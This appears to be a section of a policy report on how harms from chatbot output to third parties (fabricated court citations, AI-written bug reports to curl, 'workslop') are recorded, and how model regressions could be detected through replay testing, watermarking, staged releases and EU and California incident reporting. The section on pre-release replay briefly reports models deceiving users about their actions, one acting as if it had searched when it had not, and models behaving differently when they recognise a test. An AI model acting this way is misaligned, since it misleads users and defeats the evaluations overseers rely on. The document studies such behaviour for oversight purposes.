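A judge can order a lawyer to explain a reference, while a journal can only ask an author which chatbot supplied it. Chatbot output also makes extra work for judges, who have to look up the citations, for software maintainers, who sort through invented bug reports, and for employees whose colleagues send them poor AI-written work. These people notice harms that never appear in user ratings, and some of them keep records.

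### The register of court decisions

The main register is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. He lists a decision if the court discussed AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that a party had relied on material AI invented, usually a citation to a nonexistent case but sometimes a false quotation or a made-up argument. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where a court considered AI use but did not confirm it. He does not try to count every false citation in court filings.

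| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The May 2026 count comes from Charlotin's own page. The others come from sources that quoted it: the programmer Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal AI tools.

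The register is still growing, but its growth is no longer accelerating, and the number of new cases may be falling. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a legal scholar found fewer cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. The two findings are compatible if the first quarter was the peak. The counts for the latest quarters may also be too low, because Charlotin finds some decisions months late.

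*Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that the Canadian site Courtready found 8 decisions involving case law invented by AI from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from the first nine months of 2026. The monthly rate in 2026 was nearly double that of 2025. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee includes both suspected and confirmed cases, so his totals are not directly comparable with the others.

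### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, read the court orders in 114 American cases that involved lawyers and were listed in Charlotin's register up to 7 October 2025. Of the 129 law firms and public offices responsible, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty document in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%.

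This does not show that small firms make more mistakes per filing. Most American law firms are small, and nobody knows how many filings each kind of firm writes with AI. Large firms may use chatbots just as much but have junior lawyers check the citations, so that fewer of the chatbots' errors reach a judge.

Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases in which people represented themselves. Vaquill counted 885 such cases (59%) among the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. In Canada the share is 83%. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said in August that filings by people without lawyers had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts now have to check one by one. For these litigants the chatbot may be the only help they can afford, so some of the harm to courts comes with a benefit to the user.

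### One case from the chatbot to the sanction

Mata v. Avianca, a New York case from 2023, was the first to become widely known. The airline Avianca had asked the court to dismiss an injury claim. The claimant's lawyers had a research subscription that gave them little access to federal decisions, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents. They filed a brief that cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist.

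Avianca's lawyers and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, questioned the citations. The claimant's lawyers stood by the citations and filed what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also written the copies, which contained more false citations. On 22 June 2023 Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion.

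Nobody has published how many hours opposing lawyers and courts have spent dealing with fabricated cases. Pfefferkorn notes that opposing lawyers have to search for cases that do not exist, and that courts must take care not to repeat them in their own opinions. Awards of legal fees to the other side come closest to measuring the cost of that time, but the register combines them with fines. The largest sum it lists for an American lawyer is $110,204, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky.

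An invented case can also remain in the legal record. Castel's opinion names several of the fictitious decisions, so a later search for one of them can lead to a real judgment. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian recalls spending that June evening refreshing Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, to see how a new era of legal information would begin.

### How much of the cost reaches the user

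Sanctions raise f, the share of the harm that comes back to the user, but only slightly for most people. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that about 19% of cases up to mid-December 2025 had led to fines, and that most of the American fines were below $5,000. Of 587 entries for American lawyers, Vaquill found that 158 listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction. In Canada, 77% of cases ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

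Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, perhaps because he had filed all four documents before any court reacted. Most lawyers appeared only once, but this is weak evidence that being caught makes people check, because a lawyer who still doesn't check may not have been caught again.

Courts also tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit what they did. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to tell the court which tool they used.

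### The missing name of the chatbot

Most decisions still do not identify the AI tool. In Charlotin's register, "Implied" in the tool field means the court inferred AI use from the text, and "Unidentified" means nobody established which product was used.

| Sample | Cases | Tool named | Most often named |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lawyers, June 2023 to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 114 | 34 (30%) | ChatGPT, 18 |
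| American lawyers, up to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 587 | 117 (20%) | ChatGPT, about 57 |
| All countries and parties, 9 to 23 January 2026 (Charlotin) | 50 | 3 (6%) | ChatGPT, 2 |

The last row is a tally of the 50 newest decisions that Charlotin had listed in late January 2026. Only one gives a model version, GPT-4o. Many of the 50 involve people without lawyers, whom courts probably question less closely about their tools.

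ChatGPT accounts for about half of the named tools in both samples of lawyers, which could just reflect its share of use. Products sold to lawyers also appear, including Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools. Even a court that asks may not learn which tool produced the errors. The lawyer in Fletcher named two legal research services among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced them.

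### Bug reports to curl

Software maintainers receive AI-written text from strangers who hope for a reward. One example is curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and televisions. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. When someone uses a chatbot to write a report, the third parties are the volunteers who have to read it.

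In January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would stop at the end of the month. The scheme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% did. He blamed AI-written reports, a decline in reports that people seemed to have written themselves, and reporters who tried to make harmless findings look critical.

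Even before that, most reports were worthless. Of the first 477, Stenberg found that 73 were vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. The volunteers dismissed most of these 311 within minutes. A worthless report written with a chatbot looks like a good one and takes much longer to debunk. In May 2025 a reporter described an attack through HTTP/3, a newer protocol for web traffic, and included the output of a debugging session. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the session was fake and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

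In mid-2025 Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every genuine flaw reported. At the old rate of 15.4%, it would spend 10 to 78 hours. The actual time spent before 2025 was probably lower still, since the bad reports were easier to spot.

The senders bore little of this burden. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation for bad ones, but anyone can open a new account. Stenberg tried requiring senders to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, and public ridicule worked somewhat better.

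By April 2026, Stenberg was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* that bad AI reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, about twice as many were arriving as in 2025, and the share that were real vulnerabilities was back to 15 to 16%. In May, he wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report was arriving a day. Willison (2026) quoted his remark that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

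Curl's volunteer maintainers were more overloaded than before, but their work now made curl safer for the people who depend on it. In the notation used earlier, c had become negative for curl's users but was still positive for its maintainers.

It is hard to say why the reports improved, because several things had changed at once. The rewards had ended, which should have put off people who only wanted money. The project had also moved its reports to GitHub and, on 1 March, back to HackerOne. Better AI tools are the most likely reason, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a poll he called unscientific that they saw the same trend. In 2025, curl's experience may have been unusually bad, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase at comparable projects such as Ruby and Node when the bad reports were at their worst.

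curl's records have an advantage over the court register, because the project knows how many reports it received as well as how many were bad. A sharp change in that share shows up within weeks. But the reporters rarely say which model they used, and Stenberg writes that the team does not care.

### Poor AI-written work from colleagues

BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed American desk workers online in August and September 2025 about receiving what they called "workslop". They published the results in Harvard Business Review. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* gives their definition as work that looks good but has too little in it to help get the task done.

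According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of 1,150 respondents had received AI-generated workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to sort out. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since applying it to every employee would give $22 million. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% of workslop came from colleagues at the same level and 18% from subordinates to their managers.

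Respondents had to judge both that the work was bad and that AI had written it, and they could be wrong about either. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* says more cautiously that employees "believe" they received it, and gives the sample as 1,004. The sample sizes may differ because the survey was still running, as Futurism reported. People also wrote padded reports before chatbots existed, and the survey has no earlier figure to compare with, so some of the 40% may be reporting the same kind of poor work they received before.

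The estimates also fit together poorly. Respondents thought that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. At $40 an hour, $186 a month pays for about 4.7 hours, or a little over two incidents. If those incidents were 15.4% of everything a person received, the total would be about 15 items a month, far too few for most desk jobs. Respondents probably counted any careless AI-written email towards the 15.4% but thought of a serious incident when they estimated the time lost. BetterUp also has an interest in a large number, because it presents its own platform as the solution.

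The survey does suggest one way the harm could also affect the sender. Recipients said they considered such colleagues less creative, capable and reliable than before. Unlike the customer of an insecure shop, the recipient in an office knows who sent the document. But the sender's opinion of the chatbot will change only if someone tells them about the harm.

### Requests for works that do not exist

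Librarians and archivists are in a similar position to the curl team when a reader asks for a book that a chatbot invented. Individual accounts, such as one a hospital librarian gave Retraction Watch, show that invented references reach them, but not how often.

A library's log of failed requests would be good evidence, because each one comes from somebody who believed the reference, and the library can calculate what share of all requests failed. Readers have always asked for misremembered titles, so the library would need to compare that share with figures from before late 2022, as in the audits of scientific papers. Archives would have more trouble, because a catalogue may describe a box of letters without listing each one, and an archivist may need hours to be reasonably sure that a letter does not exist.

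### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of decisions in a register of court cases is a product like the one for fabricated references in published papers, with an extra factor for detection:

C = n · h · k · d

where n is the number of filings that people write with a chatbot, h is the share of those in which the chatbot invents a citation, k is the share of the faulty ones that people file without correcting, and d is the share of these that a judge notices and writes about and that the register's keeper then finds. Again, only h is a property of the chatbot. With invented figures of 100,000 filings, 10%, 40% and 10%, the register gains 400 decisions. The same doubling can come about in four ways.

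| What changes | From | To | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people use chatbots for filings (n) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800 |
| A new version invents citations more often (h) | 10% | 20% | 800 |
| People check less (k) | 40% | 80% | 800 |
| Judges or the register's keeper find more (d) | 10% | 20% | 800 |

As with published papers, the changes can hide each other, so a better chatbot can look worse if enough new people start using it.

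There are signs that both the number of filings with invented citations and the share that is detected have changed. In Canada the share of cases from people without lawyers rose from 78% in March 2026 to 83% in the autumn, which is consistent with chatbots spreading among people who had no other help. Judges in Quebec now check references one by one. Charlotin has built a program that looks for invented citations and uses it on some of the entries in his database. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court had not established whether a brief contained invented citations, and the program found at least two. He also relies on tips, and credits one contributor for nine of the 50 decisions from January 2026.

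Detection can also decline. Judges told Bloomberg Government that invented cases distract them from the merits, and a judge who has written the same warning many times may start deciding cases without mentioning the false citations. The reported fall in mid-2026 could therefore mean better chatbots, more careful litigants, tired judges or a delay in the register. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts that American courts should have to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make d more stable for sanctions, but it would miss the many cases that end in a warning, and n would still be unknown.

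A decline in one chatbot's quality would be even harder to detect. The register gains about 150 decisions a month, enough to distinguish a 20% rise from chance, but at January's rate only about three of them would name a model version. The decisions also appear weeks or months after the chatbot gave its answer, and the delay varies by case, so a sudden decline would show up as a gradual rise in decisions.

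## Who could detect a regression, and with what data

A chatbot company can look up which model version wrote any answer, but it doesn't learn whether a user filed a chatbot-written brief in court or put chatbot-written code on a website. Courts, journals, vulnerability databases and schools record what went wrong, often months later, but their records almost never identify the version that wrote the text. Showing that an update harmed third parties requires linking the company's records to theirs.

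### What each organisation can see

The incentives in the table are judgements about what each party stands to gain or lose.

| Party | What it knows | What it can't see | Its incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Every request and answer, the exact version, the ratings | What users did with the answers | Fix faults that drive users away; avoid evidence that could support a lawsuit |
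| Employer that gives its staff a chatbot | Often the version, and its own bugs and complaints | Harm to outsiders who don't complain | Fix faults that cost money; keep breaches quiet |
| Vulnerability database | Published flaws and their fixes | Who or what wrote the faulty code, in most cases | Publish quickly and accurately |
| Journals and preprint archives | Reference lists and submission dates | Which chatbot the author used, and when | Avoid corrections; spend little staff time on checks |
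| Courts | The filing, and whatever the lawyer admits | The version, and false citations that nobody looks up | Get through the caseload |
| Schools and exam authorities | Marks with and without supervision | How students used a chatbot | Show good results |
| Readers of persuasive messages | The message and their own decision | Often, that AI wrote it | None, unless they find out that it misled them |

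An employer may have records of both the chatbot's changes and later harm to third parties. For example, a software company can compare the dates its coding assistant changed with the flaws its customers later report. But a single company has few confirmed flaws to count and good reasons not to publish them.

Health services also keep detailed records of outcomes. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a study by Olsen and co-authors, who searched psychiatric notes from 1.5 million people in Denmark. They found 38 cases in which using a chatbot had caused harm, for example by strengthening a delusion. These patients were users, but a similar search might find people harmed by what someone else wrote with a chatbot. The method is hard to extend because health services worry about confidentiality and lawsuits, and chatbot companies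 treat usage data as commercially sensitive. Doctors also have little reason to record a chatbot's version number.

### Comparing versions before release

A company can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by testing the text its model produces. The Bochum researchers did this from outside the companies for eight proprietary models, and de Moura and colleagues report spending no more than $600 on those models for about 95,000 programs, or less than a cent each. They recommend that companies compare every release with its predecessor for each type of weakness.

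References take even less work to test. Chatbots with web search invented roughly 5% of their links in the tests described earlier. If an update raised that rate to 10%, a company that checked about 430 references from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The effort of checking can't explain why a company would miss such a change.

A fixed set of tasks may not resemble what users ask for, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI addresses this by replaying old conversations:

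1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Another model grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
4. After the release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, which shows how good the forecast was.

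OpenAI tested the replay on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replay had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI could also compare the replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

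Small changes were much harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product.

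The 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about what the model has done. A company could add invented references or insecure code in the same way, since a grader or a checking program can find both in the text of a reply, but it could not add lost learning, which only shows up in what the student does later.

The main study also excluded conversations with attached files, as well as business accounts, the API (the connection through which other companies build the model into their own products) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Lawyers and professional programmers probably use these services more than the average person does, so the sample may miss much of the work that reaches third parties. In a separate experiment, the team replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, with another model imitating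 the responses of the software tools. When the imitating model had enough background information, a model asked to spot the real session did no better than chance. Replaying coding work before a release therefore seems feasible, though more complicated than replaying a chat.

### Marking the output

Researchers could compare versions already in use if they could tell which version had written each output. *Vibe Security Radar* relies on marks that coding tools leave in commits, but the marks identify the tool and usually not the version.

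The European Union's AI Act will soon require marks on a much wider range of material. Article 50(2) requires companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

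Courts could use such a mark to establish that a brief came from a chatbot, which they now often have to infer. The mark would not reveal a regression, because it only has to show that AI produced the text, not which version of the chatbot did. A company could add the version without revealing anything about the user. But a mark can be lost when people copy text between programs and reword it, and a reference of only a line or two leaves little room to hide one.

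### Releasing an update in stages

A company could run an A/B test for much longer than the week that Meta used. It could keep a small random group on the old version for six months and compare what happens to that group with what happens to users on the new version.

Some consequences would appear in the company's own logs. A lawyer who cited an invented case may come back to ask how to answer the judge, and a programmer may ask for help after a breach. A program could count such requests in both groups without anyone reading individual conversations. This would detect only the harms that the user eventually learns about.

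If a company released the update region by region and published the dates, outsiders could make the comparison themselves. An exam authority could compare students in regions that got the update in September with students in regions that got it the following spring. Both groups would sit the same exam in the same year, so a harder paper or a new rule on cheating would not distort the result. In practice, the authority would need even more students than the large numbers worked out in the section on learning, because students in the same region resemble one another and can switch to a different chatbot.

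A company that released an update to users in random order would avoid a weakness of the Chinese study of school records, in which students chose when to start using AI. It would have to pay to keep the old version running, and it should not delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

### Looking for a jump in published papers

Without the company's help, an outsider has to look for a change in public records around the release date. Fabricated references are the most promising case because there are so many of them. The illustrative calculation below starts from a rate of 0.27%, which Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025. The other figures are assumptions.

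Suppose that one product causes a tenth of the fabricated references, which is 0.027% of all references, and that an update doubles its rate. The total rises from 0.27% to 0.297%. The number of references that a researcher needs from each period, before and after, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The answer is about 610,000 references.

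That assumes the researcher can identify every fabricated reference. If ordinary matching errors add one percentage point to both shares, the researcher needs about 2.7 million references to tell 1.27% from 1.297%.

Invented references also cluster within papers, because an author who copies one from a chatbot has often copied others. Papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If we assume a correlation of 0.02 between references in the same paper, the required sample size roughly doubles.

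PubMed Central adds about 3 million references a month, judging by Zhao's figures.

| Assumption | References needed in each period | Time for PubMed Central to add them |
|---|---|---|
| Every fabrication identified, no clustering | 610,000 | 6 days |
| Matching errors add one percentage point | 2.7 million | 4 weeks |
| Matching errors and clustering | 5.5 million | 8 weeks |

The archive is therefore large enough, even on the least favourable line. Timing is the harder problem because the rate is already rising. The increase Topaz and colleagues found between 2025 and early 2026 is equivalent to about 7% a month. The update in the example raises the total by 10%, as much as the existing growth adds in about six weeks.

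The increase would also be gradual. If journals' publication delays are spread evenly between 100 and 200 days, it would begin after 100 days and take another 100 to reach its full size, raising monthly growth from about 7% to about 10% for a little over three months. A researcher who saw this could not easily rule out that more authors had started using chatbots, or that journals had cleared a backlog. Preprints avoid the journal's delay, but authors may still spend months writing.

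A model version may be gone by the time a study of it is published. OpenAI deployed four versions of its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, so two or three could be released and replaced while a paper was in review. Other companies release new models in the same period. According to the dates in the Bochum study, MiniMax, Qwen and Google released new flagship models within eight days of each other in February 2026, and MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai released three more within two weeks in June. A jump in harm to third parties later that year could come from any of these companies' models, or from those of companies that the study left out.

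Even a company with perfect records would find small changes hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a version's lifetime than from one version to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The largest changes did occur between versions, which suggests that comparing data from before and after a release will work best for detecting big regressions.

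Zhao and colleagues did find a break in the public series, but it marks the arrival of chatbots in general, not one release.

### Which harms companies have to report

A regulator could join the two kinds of record if companies had to tell it about harm. The AI Act requires some of this. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

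- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" covers harm to third parties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the examples of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on a wrong analysis of a medical image, and a recruitment system that discards good candidates because of their gender. It also lists a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction, so a regression that led to serious harm could count as a serious incident.

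That guidance covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. Ordinary chatbots are usually not in this group. The high-risk rules do not start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, their supervisor within the European Commission. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting that duty, sets deadlines that run from when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining categories. The report has to describe the victims, the chain of events and the model involved, which under the Code's definition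 includes the relevant version.

Such a report would connect a version with its consequences, but few of the harms in the earlier sections are likely to lead to one. The following table compares those harms with the reporting categories.

| Harm | Closest category | Why most cases would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Attackers never use most flaws, and few people trace a breach back to the AI that wrote the code |
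| Fabricated references | Serious harm to health, if a doctor relied on one | Most cost a reader or a judge some time |
| Persuasive text | Infringement of rights, or serious harm to property | A changed opinion or a lost freelance job is neither |
| Work without learning | Serious harm to health, if an incompetent graduate injures someone | Too many years and other causes lie in between |

The Commission's draft sets a fairly high bar for property damage, which has to make the property unusable for its purpose and should cost more than 5% of the purchase price. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. This can include harms that affect many people, but each harm has to infringe a right. The Code lets a company combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but it does not treat thousands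 of minor incidents as a serious one.

In the invented example, the update would add about 800 fabricated references a month to PubMed Central alone. Together they could waste a great deal of readers' time and mislead some of them, but almost none would meet a threshold individually.

It is also hard to show that an update caused a particular harm. Under the draft guidance, an incident is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. If an update doubles the rate at which a chatbot invents references, half of the inventions would have happened anyway, so there is a 50% chance that the update caused any particular one. After a smaller increase the chance would be below 50%, so the update would not meet the test for any particular invention, however many people it affected. An authority could avoid the problem by treating each invented reference as the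 malfunction, but then the report would not show whether the new version was worse than the old one.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Code leaves companies some leeway because it does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A cautious company might report a regression that had hurt many people slightly. But it has little reason to, because the Code's deadlines start only once the company knows its model was involved. The Code does ask companies to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell third parties how to report them.

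Such a channel would be new for some companies. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025 and found that none identified who was accountable for responsible AI. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but releasing a slightly worse model is not in itself a breach.

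California law sets a higher threshold. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The reportable categories mostly concern deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Eight hundred invented references spread across hundreds of papers would not meet that definition, because they are not a single incident.

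Even without an incident, the AI Office can request documents and, in some circumstances, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An official panel of scientists can also alert it to a Union-wide risk, which is a more natural route for evidence like Zhao's. But the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and old and small models invent references too. A company could argue that these powers are not meant for this kind of harm, however widespread it is.

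### Transparency reports and outside evaluators

The remaining option is for companies to publish how often their models produce harmful output. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the AI Act was still a draft. Social media companies already publish reports on harmful posts, and outsiders can see many of those posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders know less about them. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to define each type of harmful output, explain how they detect it, and report how often it occurred and how well their safeguards worked. They include harm to people outside the conversation, such as a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

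Current rules do not require this. The Code of Practice asks companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments where needed to deal with systemic risk, and a high-level description is enough.

Companies can object to the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company needs only a small sample of its conversations and can automate much of the work. This is clearly right for faults that can be checked, such as invented references. If 5% of references are invented, a company has to look up about 7,300 to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. Medical or legal advice is more expensive to judge because it takes an expert, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that covering many languages would also raise the cost. But OpenAI has already graded more than a million conversations for its replay study, so the largest companies can evidently afford a useful version of this work.

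Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A company that counts its chatbot's harmful answers creates evidence for anyone who sues it, and figures on what people use the chatbot for might help competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that not publishing will damage a company's reputation once the public expects reports, and that more competition would be good for consumers. The argument about reputation is weak as long as no company publishes, because the first to do so would look worse than its rivals. A legal requirement for all companies to publish would remove that disadvantage, but it would need common definitions so that companies couldn't lower their figures by defining harmful answers narrowly.

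The privacy objection applies much more to conversations than to statistics. Williams and colleagues published only aggregate rates from conversations with identifying details removed, but outsiders cannot check such figures. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share real conversations with independent researchers, and that the most informative evidence is therefore often available only to the company that built the model.

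Outside evaluators with only public data could notice a large regression but would often get the direction of a small one wrong. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. With these older conversations, the method correctly predicted which of two versions would behave worse 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

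Evaluators could detect regressions better if the company let them run their own checks on a random sample of real conversations, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the rates. The company would have to let them use the same grader on the old and new versions, since a stricter grader can make the new version look worse when it isn't. It would also have to let them choose which harms to check for, because a list drawn up by the company may leave out harms to people who are not its customers.

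None of this works for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because nobody collects the conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask the online services that host such models to report instead. However, the developer cannot withdraw an old version that people have downloaded, so outsiders who have a copy can run the same test on it and its successor years later.
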